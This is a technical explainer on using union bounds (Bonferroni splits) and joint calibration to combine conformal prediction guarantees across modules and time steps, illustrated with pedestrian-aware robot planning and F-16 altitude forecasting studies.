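# Union bounds for combining conformal prediction errors across modules and time steps

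## From one conformal prediction to many

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a predictive model's single answer, such as a distance of 12 metres to the car ahead, into a set or range of answers. The chance that the truth lies outside it is at most α, a level the user chooses. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their colleagues developed the idea in the late 1990s. It is attractive for machine learning because it requires no assumptions about the model. The guarantee holds even for a model that fits its data badly, although the ranges are then wide (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024).

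That guarantee covers one prediction. A robot or a self-driving car makes many, because its software has several modules (one finds objects, another estimates position, another forecasts how people will move) and each produces new output at every time step. A single bad error can cause a collision, so engineers want to know the joint coverage, which is the chance that every prediction set contains the true value. The simplest way to bound the chance of at least one error is to add up the individual chances of error. This sum, called the union bound, is always valid, but how far it exceeds the true chance depends on how often the errors occur together.

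### One prediction

Split conformal prediction, which Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002, is the version most engineers use. The developer trains the model on one part of the data and holds back the rest as a calibration set of n examples with known answers. The developer then runs the trained model on each calibration example and computes a nonconformity score, a number for how badly the prediction fits the truth. A common choice is the distance between the predicted and actual values.

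Suppose a module estimates the distance to the car ahead, and an engineer has n = 19 calibration examples. The errors in metres, sorted from smallest to largest, are 0.12, 0.15, 0.21, 0.24, 0.30, 0.33, 0.38, 0.41, 0.47, 0.52, 0.58, 0.63, 0.70, 0.78, 0.85, 0.97, 1.10, 1.34 and 2.05. The engineer accepts a 10% chance that the prediction region misses the true distance, so α = 0.1. The engineer then takes the error at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. This gives ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18, and the 18th smallest error is 1.34 metres. If the module now outputs 12 metres for a new car, the prediction region runs from 10.66 to 13.34 metres.

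The guarantee follows from counting ranks. The new example's score can't be computed yet because the true distance is unknown. But if this score and the 19 calibration scores come in random order, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 20 (ignoring ties). The true distance lies inside the region exactly when the new score is no larger than the 18th smallest calibration score, so that its rank is between 1 and 18. The chance of that is 18/20, or 90%. In general, the coverage is ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1). This is never below 1−α, and without ties it exceeds 1−α by at most 1/(n+1).

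The only assumption is that the scores are in random order. This is called exchangeability, and it means that the joint distribution of the scores stays the same when their order changes. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it, and so do draws without replacement from a finite pool. Scores on the training data do not, because the model was fitted to those examples and its errors there tend to be too small. The calibration set therefore has to be separate from the training data.

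Successive errors within one recording are not exchangeable, because where a pedestrian stands now depends on where she stood a moment ago. The usual solution, which Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023) describe in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, is to treat a whole trajectory as one example. Given n independently recorded trajectories, the n errors at step 7 form the calibration set for step 7, and the same holds for every other step. The size of each calibration set is therefore the number of recordings, however many frames each recording contains.

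The guarantee is also marginal, meaning that it holds on average over the random draw of the calibration set as well as the new example. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, explain this with a robot whose runs supply both the calibration data and the test: the stated probability describes the average over all these runs, and no individual run. An engineer who happens to draw an unusually easy calibration set will get a threshold that is too small, and will keep it for as long as the system is in use. For the distance module with its 19 examples, the coverage of the deployed region varies from one calibration set to another with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points around the 90% average. (Calibration-conditional guarantees, which limit the risk of such an unlucky draw, require a stricter threshold.)

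Small error levels need large calibration sets. With α = 0.05, the engineer's 19 examples give rank ⌈20 × 0.95⌉ = 19, the largest score, and the margin grows to 2.05 metres. With α = 0.04 the rank is ⌈19.2⌉ = 20, and there is no 20th score. The only valid region is then the whole range of possible answers, which is useless. A finite region requires (n+1)(1−α) ≤ n, and rearranging gives

n ≥ 1/α − 1.

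An error rate of 5% requires at least 19 calibration examples, 1% requires 99 and 0.1% requires 999. A new score exceeds all n calibration scores with probability 1/(n+1), so no threshold taken from those scores can achieve a lower error rate without further assumptions about the distribution.

### Adding the chances

Now take m predictions and write A_1, …, A_m for the events that each of them misses its truth. The union bound, also known as Boole's inequality, states that

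P(at least one miss) ≤ P(A_1) + … + P(A_m).

For the proof, let N be the number of misses, and let I equal 1 if there is at least one miss and 0 otherwise.

- In every possible outcome, I ≤ N.
- Taking averages of both sides, P(at least one miss) = E[I] ≤ E[N] = P(A_1) + … + P(A_m).

The last equality holds because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, whether or not the terms depend on one another. This matters for conformal prediction because the misses are almost never independent. The modules process the same scene, the time steps follow each other, and all the thresholds may come from the same recordings.

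To use the bound, an engineer divides the total miscoverage allowed for the system, the budget α, among its predictions. The Bonferroni split divides it equally, so each of the m predictions gets α/m. The shares add up to α, and joint coverage is at least 1−α. Johnstone and Cox (2021), in *Conformal Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization*, write this out for a prediction with several components, and the survey *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) applies it to forecasts over several time steps. More recently, *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a detector that monitors an image generator through T successive steps and raises an alarm as soon as a score crosses that step's threshold. By the same sum, calibrating each step at α/T keeps the chance of a false alarm anywhere in the sequence at or below α.

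The shares need not be equal, and any α_1, …, α_m that sum to at most α will work. *Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection* (2026), for instance, tracks forecasts at several horizons in many separate streams, whose error probabilities can take any values that keep their total within the budget. An engineer can therefore give more of the budget to the predictions whose regions would otherwise grow the most. The engineer should fix the shares before looking at the calibration scores, because choices based on those scores can break the symmetry between old and new examples. Even picking whichever of two models has the lower error on the calibration set loses the guarantee.

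The bound depends on every term in the sum being correct. If one module has a true miscoverage of 10% because road conditions differ from those in its calibration data, the chance of at least one miss is at least 10%, whatever share the engineer assigned to that module. Interaction between modules can easily make a term wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when a predictor's output matters only above some threshold, coverage among the selected cases can be far below the average over all cases. A motion forecaster that runs only on the pedestrians a detector has found has a similar problem, so its calibration examples should pass through the same detector.

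### Sixty predictions

A vehicle with 3 modules, each making one prediction at each of 20 time steps, makes 60 predictions per run. If the engineer calibrates each prediction at the customary 5% error level, the union bound on the chance of at least one miss is 60 × 0.05 = 3, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The same sum does bound the average number of misses, which is at most three per run. If the misses were independent and each had a probability of exactly 5%, the chance of at least one during the run would be 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%.

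Suppose instead that the engineer wants to limit the chance of any miss in the whole run to 5%. (A hazard target stated per hour of operation would have to cover every run in that hour.) A Bonferroni split gives each prediction 0.05/60 = 1/1200, or about 0.083%. By the rule for the minimum calibration size, this share requires at least 1,199 calibration examples, which here means 1,199 recorded runs. At that size the rank is also 1,199, so the largest error among the recordings sets each of the 60 regions.

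How much of the 5% the vehicle actually uses depends on how the misses fall. With exactly 1,199 recordings and no ties, each prediction misses with probability exactly 1/1200, and the possibilities look like this:

| How the 60 misses fall | Chance of at least one miss in a run | Average number of misses in a run that has any |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 5% | 1 |
| They are independent | about 4.9% | about 1.02 |
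| They always coincide | 0.083% | 60 |

If each prediction had its own rare cause of failure and no two causes ever occurred in the same run, misses would never coincide. The 60 chances of a miss would then add up exactly, and the bound would equal the true probability of at least one miss. If a single fault, such as a camera failure, caused all 60 predictions to miss together and nothing else ever went wrong, the true probability would be one sixtieth of the bound.

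Independence comes close to the worst case. When misses are rare and independent, two in the same run are rarer still, so there is almost no double counting. An engineer who could prove independence could raise each share from 0.0833% to 0.0855%, reducing the minimum number of recordings from 1,199 to 1,170. Angelopoulos and colleagues consider one predictor that uses a single threshold on m independent new cases. As the calibration set grows, the joint coverage approaches (1−α)^m, where α is the level for each case, and they conclude that it is impossible to do much better than a union bound. Sharing a threshold introduces only a little dependence. If the threshold is the largest of 1,199 scores and there are 60 new cases, a miss occurs exactly when the largest of all 1,259 scores belongs to a new case, which has a probability of 60/1259, or about 4.8%.

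The proof of the union bound also shows where any slack comes from. The difference between the two sides is the average of N − I, and N − I is zero unless a run contains two or more misses, so the bound is loose only if such runs occur. The ratio of the bound to the true probability is the average number of misses among runs with at least one, shown in the last column of the table. Runs with several misses are likely in practice, because a forecaster that has misjudged where a pedestrian is heading at step 12 will probably still be wrong at step 13. An engineer can estimate the size of the effect by counting misses per run.

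### What the split costs

A Bonferroni split has three costs, and they need separate measurement because they do not move together.

Over-coverage is the amount by which actual joint coverage exceeds the requested level. In the vehicle example it ranges from zero, when misses never coincide, to 4.9 percentage points, when they always do and joint coverage is 99.92% instead of 95%. It can never exceed the error budget. Some over-coverage comes from rounding ranks to whole numbers rather than from the union bound. With 2,398 recordings, the rule still selects the largest error as the threshold, so each prediction misses with probability 1/2399, about half its share of the budget, and the miss probabilities sum to only 2.5%. One more recording moves the threshold down to the second-largest error and brings the sum back to 5%. An engineer who measures over-coverage on a small calibration set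 may be measuring mostly this rounding effect.

Larger regions leave the vehicle's planner less free road. How much the same over-coverage enlarges them depends on how often the model makes very large errors. Suppose the 60 errors rise and fall in perfect step, so that the engineer could have given every prediction the full 5% without any loss of joint coverage. If the errors follow a normal distribution, moving from 5% to 1/1200 widens each margin by a factor of about 1.7. If they follow an exponential distribution, in which large errors are more common, the factor is about 2.4. If the chance of exceeding a given error is inversely proportional to the square of that error, the factor is about 7.7. These figures describe the true quantiles, which the engineer does not know. The largest of 1,199 observed errors is a noisy estimate of such an extreme quantile, and one unusual recording can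 enlarge a region well beyond these figures.

Splitting the error rate across predictions requires more calibration data, even when the union bound is exact. One prediction at 5% needs at least 19 recordings, while 60 predictions that share the 5% equally need at least 1,199, whether or not their errors coincide. Joint calibration, which sets a single threshold on the worst weighted error of a whole run, would again need only 19, plus any data used to choose the weights. Some applications do have too little data for the split. *Conformal Prediction with Temporal Quantile Adjustments* (2022) considered a Bonferroni split as a comparison method for long time series and noted that its intervals are always infinitely wide when the share α/T is below 1/(n+1).

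Unequal shares do not avoid this. Suppose the engineer gives the three modules 3%, 1.5% and 0.5% of the 5%, each spread evenly over the 20 steps. The modules then need at least 666, 1,333 and 3,999 recordings, respectively. If all the modules use the same recordings, the smallest share determines how many the engineer needs, so equal shares require the fewest.

Coverage can still vary widely when the calibration set is only the minimum size. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) shows that the spread of realised coverage depends only on the nominal level and the size of the calibration set, and proposes using this spread to decide how much data to collect. With 1,199 recordings, the minimum for a share of 1/1200, a given prediction has about a 14% chance of a true miscoverage more than double its share. The 5% total still holds as an average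 over calibration sets, but an engineer who deploys one vehicle relies on a single calibration set.

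## A robot among pedestrians: equal budgets over the planning horizon

A robot crossing a busy square plans its path using forecasts of where people will walk, and any of those forecasts can be wrong. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) uses the union bound to limit the chance that a forecasting error leads to a collision at any point in a run. The method is a good first case because it works with any forecasting model and adds up only one kind of error, the misses at successive time steps.

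Splitting the budget over time steps comes from earlier work on forecasting. *Conformal Time-Series Forecasting* (Stankevičiūtė, Alaa and van der Schaar, 2021) constructs intervals for the next T values of a series, such as a patient's medical readings, that all contain the true values with probability at least 1−α. It gives each step a share of α/T and proves joint coverage with Boole's inequality. On synthetic series with five future steps, 1,000 calibration series and a 90% target, all five intervals contained the true values for between 90.6% and 94.6% of test series, depending on the noise. The theorem covers networks that output all future values together, but not those that feed each forecast back in to produce the next. The union bound does not need this restriction, and Lindemann and colleagues dropped it.

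### A radius for each step

Each recording again counts as one calibration example, because its time steps depend on one another. The pedestrians' movements also depend on one another, because people make way for each other, so a scene with three people is still one example.

The developer runs the forecaster on each recording as though it were live. At time t, the forecaster uses the positions up to t to predict the positions at each later time τ. The nonconformity score for t and τ is the distance between the predicted and actual positions. If there are several pedestrians, the developer can use the largest of their errors, so that an error for any of them at this step counts as a single event. The radius C_{τ|t} is the score at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α/T)⌉. If a circle of this radius is drawn around each forecast position, the probability that any pedestrian is outside their circle is at most α/T.

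In the first of the paper's two experiments, n = 2,000, T = 20 and α = 5%, so each step gets 0.25%. The rank is 1,996, so each radius is the fifth-largest recorded error. Each step then has a miss probability of at most 5/2001. These bounds add up to just under 5% over the 20 steps, so rounding has almost no effect here.

The radii enter the plan as extra distance. The planner is a model predictive controller, which computes a whole sequence of steering and acceleration commands, carries out the first one, and then plans again using new observations. Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from every pedestrian. For each future time τ that the plan looks ahead to, the planner requires

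distance from the robot to the forecast position ≥ 0.5 m + C_{τ|t}.

With a radius of 0.3 metres, the planned path stays at least 0.8 metres from the forecast position. By the triangle inequality, a pedestrian who is within 0.3 metres of the forecast is at least 0.5 metres from the robot. The same argument works for any safety condition c(x, y) ≥ 0 on the robot's state x and the pedestrians' positions y, if moving the pedestrians by some distance changes c by at most L times that distance. The required margin is then L × C_{τ|t}.

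The robot can violate the safety distance only if there is a miss, but most misses need not cause a violation. The pedestrian may leave the circle on the side away from the robot, or the robot may be on the other side of the square. The chance of a violation can therefore be well below the chance of a miss, even when the union bound on misses is exact.

### Open-loop and closed-loop safety

Lindemann and colleagues prove two joint statements. Each of them adds up T events with a share of α/T, and each holds with probability at least 1−α:

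- At time 0 the forecaster predicts every later step of the run, and all T of these predictions are within their radii.
- At each time from 0 to T−1 the forecaster predicts one step ahead, and all T of these one-step predictions are within their radii.

The statement about time-zero forecasts supports open-loop control, in which the robot computes its path once at the start and follows it without updating it. If the planner finds a path that stays clear of all T circles, the robot keeps its safety distance throughout the run with probability at least 1−α. However, forecasts get worse further into the future, and the circles for the last steps can be too large to leave any path.

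Closed-loop control needs the statement about one-step forecasts. The robot carries out only the first command of each plan, so the plan made at time t always keeps the robot's position at time t+1 outside the one-step circle. The robot is therefore safe over the whole run if pedestrians stay within the one-step circles at all T steps. The planner still uses the radii for later times to help keep the robot out of dead ends, but the safety proof does not depend on them.

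The closed-loop theorem assumes that the planner finds a feasible plan at every step. This can fail because new observations can shift the circles and block a path that was open a moment earlier. The two statements also hold only separately. An engineer who wants to rely on both kinds of forecast in the same run has to add the error probabilities for all the events in both lists. If T = 20, there are 39 different events (the forecast made at time 0 for time 1 is in both lists), so the union bound is 39 × 0.25% = 9.75%.

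### The two experiments

The first experiment used TrajNet++, a toolkit for pedestrian forecasting. The trajectories came from ORCA, a simulator in which walkers steer around one another. Lindemann and colleagues generated 4,500 scenes with three pedestrians each and used 2,000 for training, 2,000 for calibration and 500 for testing. The forecaster was a social LSTM, a recurrent neural network that shares information between neighbouring pedestrians. Each step lasted an eighth of a second, so the 20 steps covered 2.5 seconds.

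All the time-zero forecasts were within their radii in 498 of the 500 test scenes. The budget allowed misses in 25 scenes rather than the two observed, and it would take a comparison with joint calibration to determine how much of that difference comes from the union bound. Replanning also gave more direct paths. The average cost, which penalises high speeds and serves as a stand-in for distance travelled, was about 11% lower for the closed-loop controller (367.1) than for the open-loop one (414).

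The second experiment put a car at an intersection with four pedestrians in the driving simulator CARLA. It used 1,000 trajectories for training, 1,500 for calibration and 100 for testing. Each run lasted 30 seconds and the car replanned twice a second, so a run had 60 steps. Each plan covered the next five seconds. Calibration trajectories were scarce because CARLA produces data only in real time, so the researchers divided the 5% budget by 30 instead of 60.

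Because each step gets a share of α/30 rather than α/60, the 5% guarantee covers only 30 of the 60 steps. With 1,500 trajectories, a share of α/60 was possible, but it would have set every radius to the largest recorded error. A share of α/30 sets it to the second-largest. Each step then misses with probability up to 2/1501, so the bound on the probability of a miss anywhere in the 60 steps is 8%.

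The researchers made two other practical changes. For each look-ahead distance, they used the smallest radius found at any time in the run, and they let the planner break the safety margin, with a penalty, when it had no feasible plan. The closed-loop theorem does not strictly cover the resulting system, but the system performed well. The car violated the safety distance in one of the 100 test runs, and the one-step circles held 99.985% of the time, above the required 99.83%. If the true violation rate were 5%, a test of 100 runs would show at most one violation only about 4% of the time. The open-loop controller found no feasible plan for the full 30 seconds.

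### More people and more forecasts

The closed-loop guarantee needs only one event per time step, so the union bound splits the error budget among few events. Other requirements can add many more. A separate radius for each of ten pedestrians at each of 20 steps makes 200 events. Requiring every forecast made during the run to hold at every later time makes 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 events, even with a single score for all the pedestrians. The table shows what a 5% budget requires for these event counts.

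| What must hold jointly over 20 steps | Events | Share of each event | Minimum calibration trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step forecasts, one score for all pedestrians | 20 | 0.25% | 399 |
| One-step forecasts, ten pedestrians separately | 200 | 0.025% | 3,999 |
| All pairs of forecasting time and target time, one score for all pedestrians | 210 | about 0.024% | 4,199 |
| All pairs, ten pedestrians separately | 2,100 | about 0.0024% | 41,999 |

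Separate radii can help when some people are much easier to predict than others, because with a single score the largest error in the scene sets the margin for everyone. The single score also depends on the number of people, since the largest of ten errors tends to exceed the largest of three, so calibration scenes should contain about as many people as the robot will meet. Lindemann and colleagues left the case of an arbitrary number of pedestrians to future work.

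Covering all pairs of times helps keep the planning problem feasible. Suppose that at time 0 the robot's goal lies outside the circle forecast for time 20, and that at time 2 a new forecast moves the circle onto the goal. A planner that uses only the latest forecast then has no feasible plan. But if both circles are valid, the pedestrian must be where they overlap, so the robot only has to avoid the overlap and its old plan still works. This requires the old and new circles to be valid simultaneously, which neither of the two joint statements ensures.

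In *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees*, Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas (2024) cover all the pairs without a union bound. For each pair (t, τ), they use the largest error on the training data, σ_{τ|t}, to measure how hard that forecast is. They divide each error in a calibration trajectory by the σ for its pair, and the largest ratio is the trajectory's score. Ordinary conformal prediction at level α gives a threshold R for this score, and the radius of the circle for each pair is R × σ_{τ|t}. If a new trajectory's score is at most R, all 210 of its errors are within the radii of their circles.

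The planner then has to avoid only one of the circles forecast so far for each future time. Any plan that was feasible at the start remains feasible, and the researchers prove that if the controller has a feasible plan at time 0, it will have one at every later step. This removes the assumption behind the earlier closed-loop theorem.

Stamouli and colleagues tested the method with three simulated pedestrians over 20 steps, a 10% error budget and 610 calibration trajectories. A Bonferroni split over 210 pairs would have needed at least 2,099. Of 1,000 test trajectories, 973 stayed within the new regions and 984 within those of the 2023 method. They conclude that their regions are tighter, but 973 is higher than expected. A jointly calibrated threshold has no slack from a union bound, so about 900 trajectories, give or take 15, should have stayed within the new regions. Either the test trajectories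 were easier than the calibration trajectories or the count covered fewer forecasts than all 210 pairs, and they do not discuss the difference. A single simulated run shows the benefit for planning more directly. The 2023 controller classified the target as safe at time 0 but unsafe at time 2 and had no feasible plan left, while the new controller had a feasible plan through to the end.

Liang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction*, automatically tune the confidence level so that the planner has a feasible path. In a union bound, the tuned level would then determine the term for each step, and the total would be known only after planning.

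In crowded scenes, a good forecast for every obstacle may take too long to compute. In *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments*, Yang, Lee and Han (2025) estimate each obstacle's collision risk. They send the risky obstacles to an accurate, slow forecaster and the others to a fast, rough one. Each forecaster has its own radii. If time runs out, the planner ignores the obstacles with the lowest estimated risk.

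Their joint statement covers every obstacle that receives a forecast, over the whole forecast. It divides the budget by the number of forecast steps times the number of those obstacles. With the 40 obstacles and 30 steps of their experiments, this could mean 1,200 events, each allowed an error probability of about 0.004%, and at least 23,999 calibration trajectories. The statement covers only one planning time, but the robot took about 170 steps to reach its goal. The one-step circles are again enough for closed-loop safety. At each planning time, the chance that any forecast obstacle leaves its one-step circle is at most 5%/30, or 0.17%, but over 170 steps this bound adds up to about 28%.

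The choice of forecaster also depends on the situation, and an obstacle that looks risky may be harder to predict than the average one in the calibration data. A budget that covered all 40 obstacles under both forecasters would remove this problem, but it would have to be split across 2,400 events. The number of obstacles with a forecast also changes from step to step. Because the algorithm computes its radii in advance at a fixed level, an engineer would have to divide the budget by the largest number that could occur.

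Dropped obstacles are outside the guarantee altogether, and the experiments show how much this can matter. Yang and colleagues ran 500 episodes at each of several limits on computing time and counted those in which the robot reached its goal without a collision:

| Time for forecasting | Both forecasters | Accurate forecaster only | Fast forecaster only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 ms | 93.0% | 71.0% | 93.8% |
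| 45 ms | 96.0% | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| 60 ms | 97.0% | 97.4% | 95.8% |

With 30 milliseconds, the accurate forecaster could handle only some of the obstacles, and the success rate fell to 71%. Its radii were smaller than the other forecaster's, and the joint guarantee held for the obstacles it covered. The collisions were with obstacles that the union bound did not include.

### When pedestrians react to the robot

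The main objection to all these guarantees is that people react to robots. Lindemann and colleagues assume that the robot's movements do not change how the pedestrians walk, which was true in their experiments because the robot moved among recorded trajectories. A real pedestrian may stop, speed up or step aside when a robot approaches. The errors in deployment then have a different distribution from the calibration errors, and the per-step miscoverage can exceed α/T. If reactions raise it from 0.25% to 1%, the union bound over 20 steps rises from 5% to 20%. Joint calibration does not solve this problem, since its single threshold comes from the same recordings.

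Recording new data with the robot present does not solve the problem either, because the new data give new radii, the new radii change the robot's path, and the pedestrians react to the new path.

An engineer who can bound the size of the shift should add the correction to the total, after the union bound. Suppose the robot's presence changes the probability of any event concerning a whole trajectory by at most one percentage point (a total variation distance of at most 0.01). The probability of at least one miss in the run was at most 5% before the shift, so it is at most 6% afterwards. Correcting every step instead gives 0.25% + 1% = 1.25% per step, which sums to 25% over the 20 steps.

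Two papers from November 2025 deal with the circularity by recalibrating repeatedly. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, start with a controller that has no safety margins, record how the other agents behave around it, and compute radii. They then deploy the controller with these radii and repeat the process until the radii stop changing. The process converges if each change in the radii causes a smaller change in the next radii. To ensure this, they assume one constant that limits how much the trajectories can change per unit change in the radii, another that limits the reverse effect, and a product of the two below 1. The safety guarantee they aim for applies to the final controller.

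For each look-ahead distance, the score is the largest error anywhere in the run. A single threshold therefore covers all the one-step forecasts in a run, with no sum over time steps. In simulations with two and three interacting agents, the method improved success rates by up to 9.6% compared with other planners based on conformal prediction.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, want a guarantee for every round of this process and not only for its end point. They also use the largest error over the run as the score. After each round they compute the radius q that would have been right for the controller just used, and add an allowance for how far the pedestrians' paths could change in response to the next controller. The allowance depends on the new controller, which depends on the new radius, so the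 radius appears on both sides of the condition:

new radius ≥ q + κ × |new radius − old radius|.

Here κ measures how strongly a change in the radius feeds back through the planner and the pedestrians' reactions. Suppose the old radius was 2 metres, the data give q = 1.2 metres, and κ = 0.5. The smallest solution is (1.2 + 0.5 × 2)/1.5, or about 1.47 metres. The radius shrinks only part of the way to 1.2 metres, because a larger change in the robot's behaviour could provoke a larger reaction from the pedestrians. The method needs κ < 1 and a first radius that the engineer already knows to be safe.

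The guarantee is calibration-conditional, which affects how well it would combine with a split over time steps. To be 95% confident with 1,000 recorded runs, the researchers subtract 3.9 percentage points from the 10% budget and calibrate at 6.1%. If the 10% were split equally over 20 steps, each step would get 0.5%, and the same correction would use up that entire share unless there were more than about 60,000 runs. Most of this requirement arises because the correction is rough, since an exact calculation for a single step at the same confidence needs only 598 runs.

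Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the method on a car and a pedestrian who moves away as the car approaches, using a forecaster that ignored this reaction. Each run had only five steps of 0.1 seconds. They repeated the experiment in rounds of 1,000 runs. The radius and the path's objective value settled after a few rounds, and coverage stayed at the required level. But the condition κ < 1 sometimes failed, and they then treated an estimate of κ as a setting to tune. The experiment therefore supports the update rule in practice more than it confirms the theorem. The planner is also open-loop within each run, so the guarantee does not extend to a robot that replans while the pedestrian is reacting.

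Pedestrian behaviour can also change for reasons unrelated to the robot, such as denser traffic or poor visibility. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (February 2026) addressed this case with a generative model that produces synthetic calibration scores for the conditions the robot observes. Each score is the largest weighted error over all planning times, forecasts and agents. They then enlarge the resulting threshold to allow for the remaining difference between the synthetic and real scores.

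The test used a simulated two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles and ten versions of the environment, each further from the original calibration data than the last. A planner that followed the 2023 approach, with fixed calibration data, often violated the safety distance when it ran open-loop. Synthetic data without the enlarged threshold also led to violations. With the enlarged threshold, coverage stayed at or above the 90% target in all ten environments, and the robot almost never came too close to an obstacle. Replanning reduced collisions for every method, even where coverage had fallen below the target, because the robot could correct its path before a bad forecast caused a collision.

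Each planning step took less than half a second when generating 500 to 1,000 synthetic scores, compared with about 42 milliseconds for planning alone. The simulation advanced in steps of an eighth of a second, so planning times near half a second would be too slow to replan at every step. Rahaman and colleagues leave obstacles that respond to the robot to future work. Adaptive conformal prediction can follow such changes by adjusting the radius during the run, but it controls the average rate of misses over time and does not bound the chance of a miss within a single run.

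## Measuring the over-coverage: pedestrians and a fighter jet

In the 2023 pedestrian experiment, the forecasts made at time zero missed in 2 of 500 test scenes, although the error budget allowed 25. Cleaveland and colleagues measured how much the union bound contributes to such a gap. They compared an equal split of the budget over time steps with joint calibration, which sets one threshold for a whole trajectory and so needs no union bound. Both methods used the same forecasts and a 5% error budget. For simulated pedestrians, the equal split covered 99.45% of trajectories and joint calibration covered 95.58%. For the altitude of an F-16 fighter jet, the equal split covered 99.3% and joint calibration 95.3%.

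The equal split therefore used only about an eighth of its budget. For the jet, all of the unused budget comes from misses that fell in the same trajectory. For the pedestrians, about two fifths comes from having few calibration trajectories, which is a separate problem.

### One threshold for a whole trajectory

Each trajectory's score is its largest scaled error, S = max(w_1R_1, …, w_TR_T), as in Stamouli and colleagues' planner. Here R_t is the forecast error at step t, and w_t is a weight the engineer chooses for that step. Ordinary conformal prediction at level α computes a threshold C from the calibration scores, and the circle around the forecast for step t has radius C/w_t.

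If a new trajectory has a score of at most C, then w_tR_t ≤ C at every step, so every error is within its radius. The usual conformal guarantee therefore applies to the whole trajectory, however strongly the errors depend on one another.

The weights matter because forecasts get worse with time. If all the weights were equal, the largest error would nearly always be at the last step, and the robot would have to keep that distance even from a pedestrian's predicted position an eighth of a second from now. Suppose typical errors are 5 centimetres at step 1 and 1 metre at step 20. Weights of 20 and 1 put them on the same scale, and a threshold of C = 2 gives radii of 10 centimetres and 2 metres.

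Other ways of combining the errors also give joint coverage, but they suit a planner less well. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (He and Yang, 2026) averages the squared errors over the horizon, after dividing each by a recent average for forecasts of the same length. Under a limit on that average, a single scaled error over T steps can be √T times as large when the others are zero as when all of them are equal. A planner that needs a safe distance at every step has to allow for that larger error.

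Sun and Yu (2022), in *Copula Conformal Prediction for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, tested an unweighted version of such a score on simulated particles over 25 steps. Its regions had an average area of 7.21, compared with 1.20 for an equal split with the same forecaster.

### Choosing the weights

Cleaveland and colleagues choose the weights on a separate part of the calibration data. In the pedestrian study, they used 50 of the 646 calibration trajectories for this and the other 596 for the threshold. They choose non-negative weights that sum to 1 and minimize the 95th percentile of the 50 scores. The sum is fixed because otherwise the best choice would be to set every weight to zero. Under this constraint, every optimal weight is positive as long as no recorded error is exactly zero, so every radius is finite.

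A solver can't handle this problem directly because it contains a maximum and a percentile. Describing the maximum exactly requires binary variables that mark which step has the largest weighted error. Cleaveland and colleagues leave these out and require only that each score be at least as large as every weighted error in its trajectory. This allows scores to be too large, but larger scores don't improve the objective, and they prove that the optimal value stays the same.

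The percentile is the value q that minimises the total distance to the scores, with distances to scores above q multiplied by 0.95 and distances to scores below it by 0.05. The researchers replace this inner minimisation problem with the conditions that its solution must satisfy. Some of these require at least one of two non-negative variables to be zero, which makes the whole problem a linear complementarity program. Solving it took 0.21 seconds on average, compared with 0.53 seconds for the version with binary variables, and the two gave practically identical weights.

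In one division of the pedestrian data, the weights fell from 0.211 at step 1 to 0.012 at step 20, so the last radius was about 18 times the first. The objective favours the early steps. Since w_t = C/r_t for a radius r_t, and the weights add up to 1,

C = 1 / (1/r_1 + … + 1/r_T).

Minimising C therefore maximises the sum of the reciprocals, which the smallest radii dominate. The program may make the circle at step 20 much larger to make the one at step 1 slightly smaller. An engineer who cares more about total area, or about the steps where the robot passes close to people, can minimise a different objective, because joint coverage holds for any weights fixed in advance.

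The weights are fixed in advance because they are computed from 50 trajectories that are kept separate from the other 596. The same formula then gives the scores of those 596 trajectories and of any new one, so these scores are exchangeable. Using all 646 trajectories to set both the weights and the threshold would tend to make the threshold too small, as calibrating a model on its own training data does.

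In the F-16 study, Cleaveland and colleagues set aside 100, 200 or 400 of the 1,000 calibration trajectories for the weights. Average coverage was 95.3% each time. Using more trajectories for the weights made the regions slightly narrower but left fewer for the threshold, and the standard deviation of coverage across trials rose from 0.77 to 0.95 percentage points.

### Where the unused budget went

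The pedestrian study used the same simulator, type of forecaster and horizon (20 steps over 2.5 seconds) as the 2023 experiment. It used 1,291 trajectories, 646 for calibration and 645 for validation. The F-16 data came from an open-source simulator of a manoeuvre that keeps the jet from hitting the ground. A small recurrent network forecast the altitude at 25 steps, also over 2.5 seconds. Of 1,900 trajectories, 1,000 were for calibration and 900 for validation. Each study consisted of 100 trials, with the data randomly split again for every trial.

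The number of calibration trajectories determines how often each step should miss. For the pedestrians, there are 646 trajectories and each step's share is 5%/20 = 0.25%. The rank is ⌈647 × 0.9975⌉ = 646, so the radius is the largest calibration error, and a new error exceeds it with probability 1/647. For the jet, there are 1,000 trajectories and each step's share is 0.2%. The rank is ⌈1001 × 0.998⌉ = 999, so the radius is the second-largest error, and a new error exceeds it with probability 2/1001.

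| | Pedestrians | F-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | 5% | 5% |
| Sum of the actual miss probabilities over all steps | 3.1% | 5.0% |
| Trajectories with at least one miss | 0.55% | 0.7% |
| Average number of missed steps in such a trajectory | 5.6 | 7.1 |

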